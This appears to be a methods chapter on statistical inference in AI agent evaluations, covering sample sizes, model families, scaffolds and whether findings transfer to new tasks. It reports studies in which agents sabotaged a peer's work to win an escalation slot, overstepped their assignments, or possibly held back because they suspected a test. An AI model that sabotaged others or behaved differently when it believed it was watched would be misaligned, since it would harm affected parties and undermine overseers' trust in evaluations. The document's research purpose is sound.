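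For the gate-code task, a plan might specify 80 new seeds, each run once with a sentence permitting the site manager to give drivers the code and once with a matched sentence about the entrance. The main test, McNemar's, would compare the share of episodes in which the code never arrives under each sentence. The experimenter would rerun any episode that had a network failure, using the same seed, and would count empty replies as failures to send the code and report their number separately. All other comparisons would be exploratory. If the main test gave p = 0.07, the experimenter could not add 20 seeds and treat a second test as the planned one. The result would be inconclusive, and settling the question would require a larger experiment with new seeds.

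## What carries over to other model families and other tasks

The experiment planned above, with 80 seeds and one main test, would cover only one site-manager model in one task. But people usually want to choose between models, predict how the next release will behave, or apply the result to a task that nobody has tested.

### Versions, families and explanations

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion about models from such experiments. The conclusions sound alike but differ in what counts as one observation.

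| Claim | Example | One observation |
|---|---|---|
| Version claim | Sonnet 4.5 withholds the gate code more often than Sonnet 5.5 in this task | An episode |
| Family claim | Claude models withhold it more often than GPT models | A model version |
| Explanatory claim | More capable models withhold it more often | A model, or a whole family if its members behave alike |

For a version claim, an experimenter can get as much precision as needed by running more episodes. That doesn't work for a family claim, because versions within a family differ. Let σ_v be the standard deviation of the true failure rates within a family, and σ_e the standard deviation of a single episode's outcome. With V versions from each of two families and n episodes per version, the difference between the family averages has variance

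2 × (σ_v²/V + σ_e²/(Vn)).

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If the standard deviation between versions is 20 percentage points and the experimenter tests two versions per family, the standard error of the difference between families can't fall below 20 points, however many episodes they run. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point difference, the experimenter would need about 16 versions per family.

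The office experiment of Yadav and colleagues does not clearly show that the model families differ, because results varied widely within each family. At baseline, the four OpenAI models reached 27.9 per cent of the task ceiling on average, with a range of 5.8 to 50.4 per cent. The two Google models averaged 54.7 per cent, with scores of 30.5 and 78.9. With the model version as the unit of analysis, the difference of 27 points has a 95 per cent interval from −32 to 86, which includes zero. The evidence would look much stronger if we treated the 30 runs as independent, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.003.

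A researcher can avoid the problem by limiting the claim to the six named models. That claim is sound, but it doesn't cover the next model from either company.

### Capability and cooperation in eight models

An explanatory claim needs still more models, because each model is a single data point. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. They measured capability by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chat replies, and correlated it with the number of tasks the model's team finished. The correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.71).

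To get an interval for a correlation r from n models, one transforms it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.16 and n = 8, this gives 0.161 ± 0.877, and converting the limits back gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.61 to 0.78. The data are therefore compatible with capable models doing much worse and with capable models doing much better. "No correlation found" is a correct description of the result, while "no correlation" is not.

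With eight models, a correlation would have had to be above about 0.71 or below about -0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 per cent power takes about 29 models. Running each model five times makes its average more precise but doesn't increase the number of models. Eight may also overstate the number of independent models, since half come from OpenAI and may share tendencies from training.

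The two measures also fit the claim poorly. The number of finished tasks depends on competence as well as cooperation, which is why the study scripted each side of the exchange separately. A correlation with the scripted-requests score would have addressed the question more directly, though that score has its own problems. The Arena score reflects how much people like a model's chat replies, and if it is a noisy measure of an agent's capability, the correlation will tend to be too small.

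The comparison of o3 with o3-mini is much more solid. The more capable o3 finished only a third as many tasks as o3-mini, and their intervals are far apart, so it is beyond reasonable doubt that o3 does worse in this environment. This one pair refutes the idea that a more capable model always does better. It doesn't show that capability makes no difference on average, or that o3 did worse because it was more capable, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

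### Two newer models that never crossed

Kanchi compared older and newer models in the security environment, where agents compete for an escalation slot. Each model played ten episodes with each of three prompts. The first did not mention the actions on the peer's incident, the second listed them, and the third also stated their effect. With the third prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10 episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The p-value for 9 against 0 is about 0.0001, or 0.0005 after Holm's correction.

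That is strong evidence for a claim about model versions. But the abstract compares the older models' 9 of 10 with the newer models' 0 of 100, and those 100 episodes come from very different conditions.

| Condition | Episodes by the two newer models | Crossings by Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Security, actions not mentioned | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Security, actions listed | 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Security, actions listed with their effect | 20 | 9 of 10 |
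| Release pipeline | 40 | 0 to 52 of 52, depending on the prompt |

Only 20 of the 100 episodes match the condition that produced 9 crossings in 10 episodes. If Sonnet 5.5 had behaved like Sonnet 4.5 in the three security conditions, it would have crossed in 15 of 30 episodes, not the 27 that a rate of 9 in 10 would imply. Pooling the episodes also makes the absence of crossings look more conclusive than it is. Zero crossings in 100 episodes suggest an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the crossing rate, but that limit applies to a mixture of prompts, some of which led hardly any model to cross. For one newer model in the matching condition, the limit is 26 per cent.

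The pool also combines two models that Kanchi says should stay separate. Opus 5.5 showed signs of evaluation awareness, so it may have held back because it suspected a test. Excluding Opus 5.5 leaves 50 clean episodes, ten of them in the critical condition.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also reject a temperature setting, so they ran at the provider's default, while the other models ran at 0. Kanchi argues that this makes their zero crossings stronger evidence. That is true if the default lets a model occasionally take a less likely action, because none of those actions was a crossing. However, by Miller's argument about rounding, a temperature of 0 can turn a strong tendency to cross into a near certainty, so Sonnet 4.5 might have crossed less often at the default. Running it at the default would be an easy way to settle this. Even if it crossed in only 6 of 10 runs, comparing that with 0 of 10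 would give a p-value of about 0.01, so temperature alone probably doesn't explain the contrast.

GPT-6 Astra, also a new model, never crossed in its 30 security episodes, but this is poor evidence of restraint because it returned no text on most calls. An agent can evidently act without writing an explanation, since Qwen3-Coder was also mostly silent but crossed in 3 of 10 episodes when the prompt stated the effect. Interpreting Astra's result would require knowing how many valid actions it took and how often it resolved its own incident.

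This leaves the two Claude models as the only new ones whose refusals we can interpret. Because both come from one developer, we can't separate the effect of newness from that of model family, or conclude from the data that newer models in general refuse. In the body of the paper, Kanchi describes a difference between the tested configurations, not a trend between generations.

The newer models mostly cited harm or fairness when they refused to sabotage a peer, so they might still overstep their assignment to help one. Sonnet 5.5 called sabotage a "tempting shortcut" and rejected it because it would harm the other participant. About 88 per cent of the stated reasons concerned harm or fairness, and only about 28 per cent concerned ownership or the limits of the assignment, with some refusals citing both. Neither environment gives an agent a reason to overstep its assignment to help its peer.

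Even within the security environment, the older models' results did not carry over well from one version of the task to the other. GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each crossed in 9 of 10 episodes in the original version, but in the rebuilt version GLM-5 crossed in 3 of 40 and Sonnet 4.5 in 27 of 40. The newer Claude models never crossed in the original version, but they did not play the rebuilt one, so we don't know whether they would have crossed there.

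An effect that appears in every model tested can still be a poor guide to the next one. In the pipeline environment, with competition and the action listed, stating the payoff raised crossings by 23 percentage points for GLM-5, 62 for Sonnet 4.5 and 87 for DeepSeek V3.2. All three increases were significant. A prediction interval estimates where the result for one more model would fall:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

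where k is the number of models, s the standard deviation of their effects and t the multiplier for k − 1 degrees of freedom. Here it is 57 ± 4.30 × 32 × 1.15, or 57 ± 159 points, which is wider than the whole range of possible effects. The formula is crude for three bounded values, but the conclusion is reasonable. In the security environment, stating the effect raised DeepSeek's crossings from 0 to 10 of 10 and left Sonnet 5.5's at zero.

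### What to match and what to report

Temperature and other settings can differ unintentionally between models. Experimenters should match these settings where possible and always report them.

| Setting | How it can create a false difference | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording was adjusted on one model and is less clear to another | Use the same text for all, and repeat with a second wording |
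| Tool format | A model chooses the right action but writes an invalid call | Use the same tools, and count invalid calls |
| Reasoning effort | One model thinks longer than another | State the level, and test more than one |
| Token, step and time limits | A wordy model runs out before it can fail or succeed | Use the same limits, and count the episodes that reach them |
| Refusals and empty replies | Silence looks like restraint, or like withholding | Count each separately from the failure |
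| Judge family | The judge is more lenient or harsher with models like itself | Use a judge from an untested family, or compare two judges |
| Version and date | The same name refers to a different model later | Give the exact identifier and the dates of the runs |

Some settings, such as reasoning effort, can't be matched exactly across model families. Two developers may use the word "high" for very different amounts of reasoning. Effort can also change the results a lot. In Cat and Dog, Claude Opus 5's rate of removing the wall rose from 0 per cent at low effort to 74 per cent at high effort. A ranking that tests each model at only one effort level could therefore reverse at another level. Plotting each model's failure rate against the tokens it used would at least show whether the models overlap.

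Time limits can make a difference in working style show up as a difference in failures. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 in several harnesses, or scaffolds, which are the programs that give a model its instructions and tools, manage its context and decide when a run ends. During the search for failures, Sonnet 5 timed out in 46 per cent of runs with Terminus 2 and in 12 to 13 per cent with three other harnesses. It also used 19.8 million input tokens per run in Terminus 2, against 3.2 to 8.6 million in the others. Some of the extra failures in Terminus 2 may therefore be tasks that Sonnet 5 had not finished when time ran out.

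It is hard to keep the models that build and judge the tasks separate from the models being tested. Huang and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Sol to build tasks, explain failures and judge them, and also test it. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that was not among the four models it tested, but Gemini 3 Flash drafted most of its tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, from the same family, was one of the four. These overlaps don't prove bias, and nobody can tell which direction any bias would run without repeating the study with a different builder or judge.

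### A common scaffold or each model's best one

If two models run in different scaffolds, a difference in their results may come from the scaffolds, as Shekkizhar and colleagues found when they tested each developer's models in a different one. One remedy is to run all models in the same scaffold. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven agent benchmarks and compared the results with the benchmarks' originally reported scores.

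Some scores rose in the common scaffold and others fell. On a database task, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7 to 63.3 per cent, apparently because structured tool calls replaced a text format that had caused parsing errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell by 11 to 36 points on three customer-service tasks. On a retail task, GPT-4o scored 61.2 per cent and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0 per cent in the original report, but the order reversed in the common scaffold, where GPT-4o scored 28.7 per cent and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7 per cent. These models are old and the original scores were recorded earlier, so part of the shift may be due to changes in the models offered under the same names.

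Zhu and colleagues see such reversals as a reason to hold the scaffold constant and report which one was used. A common scaffold is fair in one sense, since both models get the same instructions and tools. But the same reversals can also support letting the scaffold vary between models. From reading the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke their format. If so, GPT-4o's score measured how well it suited that scaffold, and a user who could choose another scaffold would learn little from the score.

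Giving each model its best scaffold suits claims about what a model can do. It also resembles deployment, where developers adjust the surrounding program until the model works. But it is hard to decide when to stop searching for a better scaffold. A team that spends a month on one model and a day on another will find a difference even if the models are equally capable. Each model needs the same amount of search effort, using tasks that don't appear in the final test.

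Studying a failure mode also makes it harder to choose the "best" scaffold, because "best" could refer to task success or to avoiding the failure. The scaffold that lets an agent finish the most releases may also make it cross most often, but choosing the one with the fewest crossings may remove the failure under study from the results. Experimenters should therefore choose the scaffold by its success on harmless tasks, without looking at the failure rate.

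A common scaffold seems the better default for an isolating environment, because the aim is usually to compare conditions within a model. If the scaffold hampers a model, it does so in the control condition too. A claim that one model fails more often than another is convincing only if it holds under both arrangements. Running every model in two or three scaffolds would also show how much the models' ranking depends on the scaffold.

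### Four failures and no overall winner

A model that avoids one failure may be prone to another. Mazumder and colleagues tested four small or older models on 900 tasks in which teams of agents do software and data work. Each task plants one item and tracks what happens to it:

- **Instruction decay** is the share of an agent's turns that break a rule in its instructions after peers have invited it to.
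- **Tracer durability** is how far a marked string, such as the name of a data source, travels through the team.
- **Consensus pollution** is the share of later replies influenced by a false statement given to one agent.
- **Cross-task leakage** is the share of private strings from one task that appear in the next.

The table ranks the models, with 1 as the best.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | Instruction decay | Tracer durability | Consensus pollution | Leakage |
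|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No model comes first on all four measures, so a single success rate would hide where each does better. Qwen delivered tracers 94.0 per cent of the way on average, against 80.3 per cent for GPT 4.1 mini, but the false statement influenced 20.7 per cent of Qwen's replies and 17.7 per cent of GPT 4.1 mini's.

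The model rankings are less certain than they appear. Mazumder and colleagues compared all six pairs of models on each measure and corrected for the 24 tests. Qwen's lead in tracer durability remained significant against every other model, but GPT 4.1 mini's lead over Qwen in consensus pollution did not, and no difference in leakage was significant. The data therefore don't rule out that Qwen is as good as the best model on all four measures. The clearest general result about failures is that Llama, the weakest model, does badly at nearly everything.

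The correlations with Arena rank are 0.8 for three measures and 0.4 for leakage. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match would have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. A correlation of 0.8 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance a third of the time. Mazumder and colleagues rightly call these figures descriptive. All four correlations are positive, which fits poorly with the idea that capability is unrelated to cooperation, but four models are too few to settle that question.

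Among arrangements that pass information through several agents, tracers did worst in all four model families where one agent had to merge several branches. Each handover in these teams lost the tracer 1.6 to 5.0 times as often as a handover in a simple chain. The comparison is within each model, so differences in scaffolds or prompts between models can't explain the gap. However, each task was written for only one arrangement, so differences between tasks may contribute to it. The researchers balanced the tasks by type and complexity, but only running the same task in different arrangements would rule this out.

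The check that the measures respond to pressure has a similar gap, because Mazumder and colleagues ran it only on Llama 3.1 8B. They increased the pressure, for example by making the peers' invitations stronger and the false facts more plausible, and all four measures moved as expected, though the trend for leakage could be due to chance. A measure that responds well in a weak model may hardly change in one that rarely fails.

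### Arithmetic presented as a loan application

The simplest way to test whether a result carries over to another task is to change only the task's story. *OrchestraBench* injects five kinds of fault into a chain of calculations in which each step depends on the previous result. It then presents the identical calculation as a loan approval, with an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. A further test repeats the plain arithmetic with two other Claude models. The table gives the share of the 30 runs in each cell that still reached the right answer.

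| Fault | Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic | Sonnet 4.6, loan approval | Opus 4.8, arithmetic | Haiku 4.5, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Two agents' outputs conflict | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The context contains a wrong value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An agent acts too early | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the story kept the order of the faults the same but changed the rates. The agent recovered from a failed tool in 30 of 30 runs of the arithmetic version, where it did the sum by hand, but in only 21 of 30 runs of the compliance version. A drop this large would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.002, if the runs are independent). An agent playing a compliance officer may be less willing to replace an official system with its own calculation, though checking this would require the transcripts. A company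 that relied on the arithmetic result would not expect failed tools to cause the trouble they caused in nearly a third of the compliance runs.

*OrchestraBench* also reports that the business roles helped the agent interpret ambiguous instructions, based on a rise in recovery from 0.30 to 0.40. The number of recovered runs rose only from 9 to 12, and the margin of error is about 24 percentage points, so the difference may be noise. Repeating the arithmetic version with the same model gave 0.33.

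The stable order is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five faults are at zero and can't change places. Some of those zeros follow from the design. If a wrong value enters a chain of exact calculations and nobody corrects it, every later result is wrong, in any story and with any model. We therefore learn little about the models when those zeros carry over.

The order did not fully hold across models. The paper describes three tiers, with ambiguous instructions in the middle, but Opus 4.8 recovered equally often from ambiguous instructions and from conflicting outputs. The paper calls the gap between tool failures and the rest "model-invariant", but it tested only three models, all of them Claude models. No one ran the loan version with Opus or Haiku. One model played every role in the chain, so it is also unclear whether the pattern holds for separate agents that exchange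 messages.

Didenko and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the cultural values of 20 models across several roles and topics, testing 11 of them in a second language and at a second temperature as well. Scores could shift by more than a fifth of the scale, yet the models kept roughly the same ranking. So it's usually safer to expect a ranking to carry over than a rate, although the reversal of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo shows that rankings can change too.

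### New tasks built around a suspected cause

Changing the story tests only one alternative task, which the experimenter chooses. Huang and colleagues' system, ProbeAgent, automates the search for others. It starts from a failed run and prompts a language model to explain the error in four parts: what the agent did wrong or left out, at what point, under what condition (the trigger), and what it should have done.

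Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet correctly but stops without saving the report. The suspected trigger is that the task requires a file at the end. ProbeAgent builds sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change the subject, data, tools or output format. One sibling might ask for a database query with the result saved in another format. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a model judge decides whether it made the same error. Saving a file with a wrong total wouldn't count, because that is a different error.

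Every task must first pass checks. A reference solution must succeed, an agent that does nothing must fail, and a separate model reviews the task for loopholes. In 1,451 rounds of task building, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed them. The most common fault was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work.

The verdict depends on m, the number of siblings tested, and ρ, the number in which the error recurred at least once:

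- agent behaviour, if m ≥ 3 and ρ/m ≥ 2/3
- weak, if m ≥ 3 and ρ/m lies between 0 and 2/3
- task-specific, if m ≥ 3 and ρ = 0
- unverified, if m < 3

Of 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had too few siblings. For 48 of the other 94, the error never recurred. For 26, it recurred in some siblings, and for only 20 did it meet the standard for agent behaviour. About half of these plausible explanations of a single failure therefore had no support in a new setting, so generalisations from one transcript are likely to be wrong often.

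The labels are rough. "Agent behaviour" means that an error recurs, but not necessarily often, because each agent normally gets three attempts per sibling and one recurrence is enough. If an error occurs independently in 30 per cent of attempts, it will appear at least once in 66 per cent of siblings, and with three siblings it will be labelled "agent behaviour" 73 per cent of the time.

Sibling tasks all contain the suspected trigger, so they also lack a control. An agent that fails to save its work in every sibling may fail to save it in tasks without the trigger too, in which case the trigger would not explain the failure. A matched set of tasks with the trigger removed would test this. In the example, the agent in these tasks would give its result in a message instead of a file.

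Recurrence in siblings doesn't show whether other models fail the same way, because the same agent attempts them all. To compare models, Huang and colleagues grouped 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness by cause. Of the 565 groups, 27 contained failures from more than one combination. The remaining failures may also occur in other models, because the system searched for different failures in each case and 361 groups contain only one failure. A stricter grouping rule reduced the number of shared groups from 27 to 13.

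They also compared nine pairs of closely related combinations. Three pairs came from the Luna, Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6 in one harness, and six from Claude Sonnet 5 in four harnesses. Four of the nine pairs shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs. This may be because failures persist across versions and harnesses, but the related pairs also started from the same four tasks, which gives them more opportunity to fail alike. The pairs overlap too, so they aren't nine independent observations. If only finished runs are counted, three of the nine pairs share a group.

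The number of groups found per model is even less suitable for comparing models. It fell from 35 for GLM-5 to 6 for GLM-5.2, but when Huang and colleagues gave both models the same tasks, the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.45). They also found no significant difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, between the two Sonnet versions, or between two harnesses for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each combination had only 18 matched trials, 12 of them from two tasks, so the comparisons could easily have missed differences of practical importance.

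For the gate-code task, an experimenter could combine sibling tasks with the missing control. Suppose the suspected cause of withholding is a coordinator's summary that leaves out the permission to share. In one sibling, a hospital agent could hold a door code for a technician, and in another, a librarian agent could hold a password for a visiting researcher. Each would have a version with the permission and a version without it. To claim that the cause operates in tasks of this kind, the experimenter has to count tasks, not episodes. If leaving out the permission increased withholding in all of five siblings, the two-sided probability of that result by chance would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.063. With six siblings it would be 0.031, so this test needs at least six independent tasks to support the claim at the 5 per cent level. A similar claim about model families would need at least six independent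 families.
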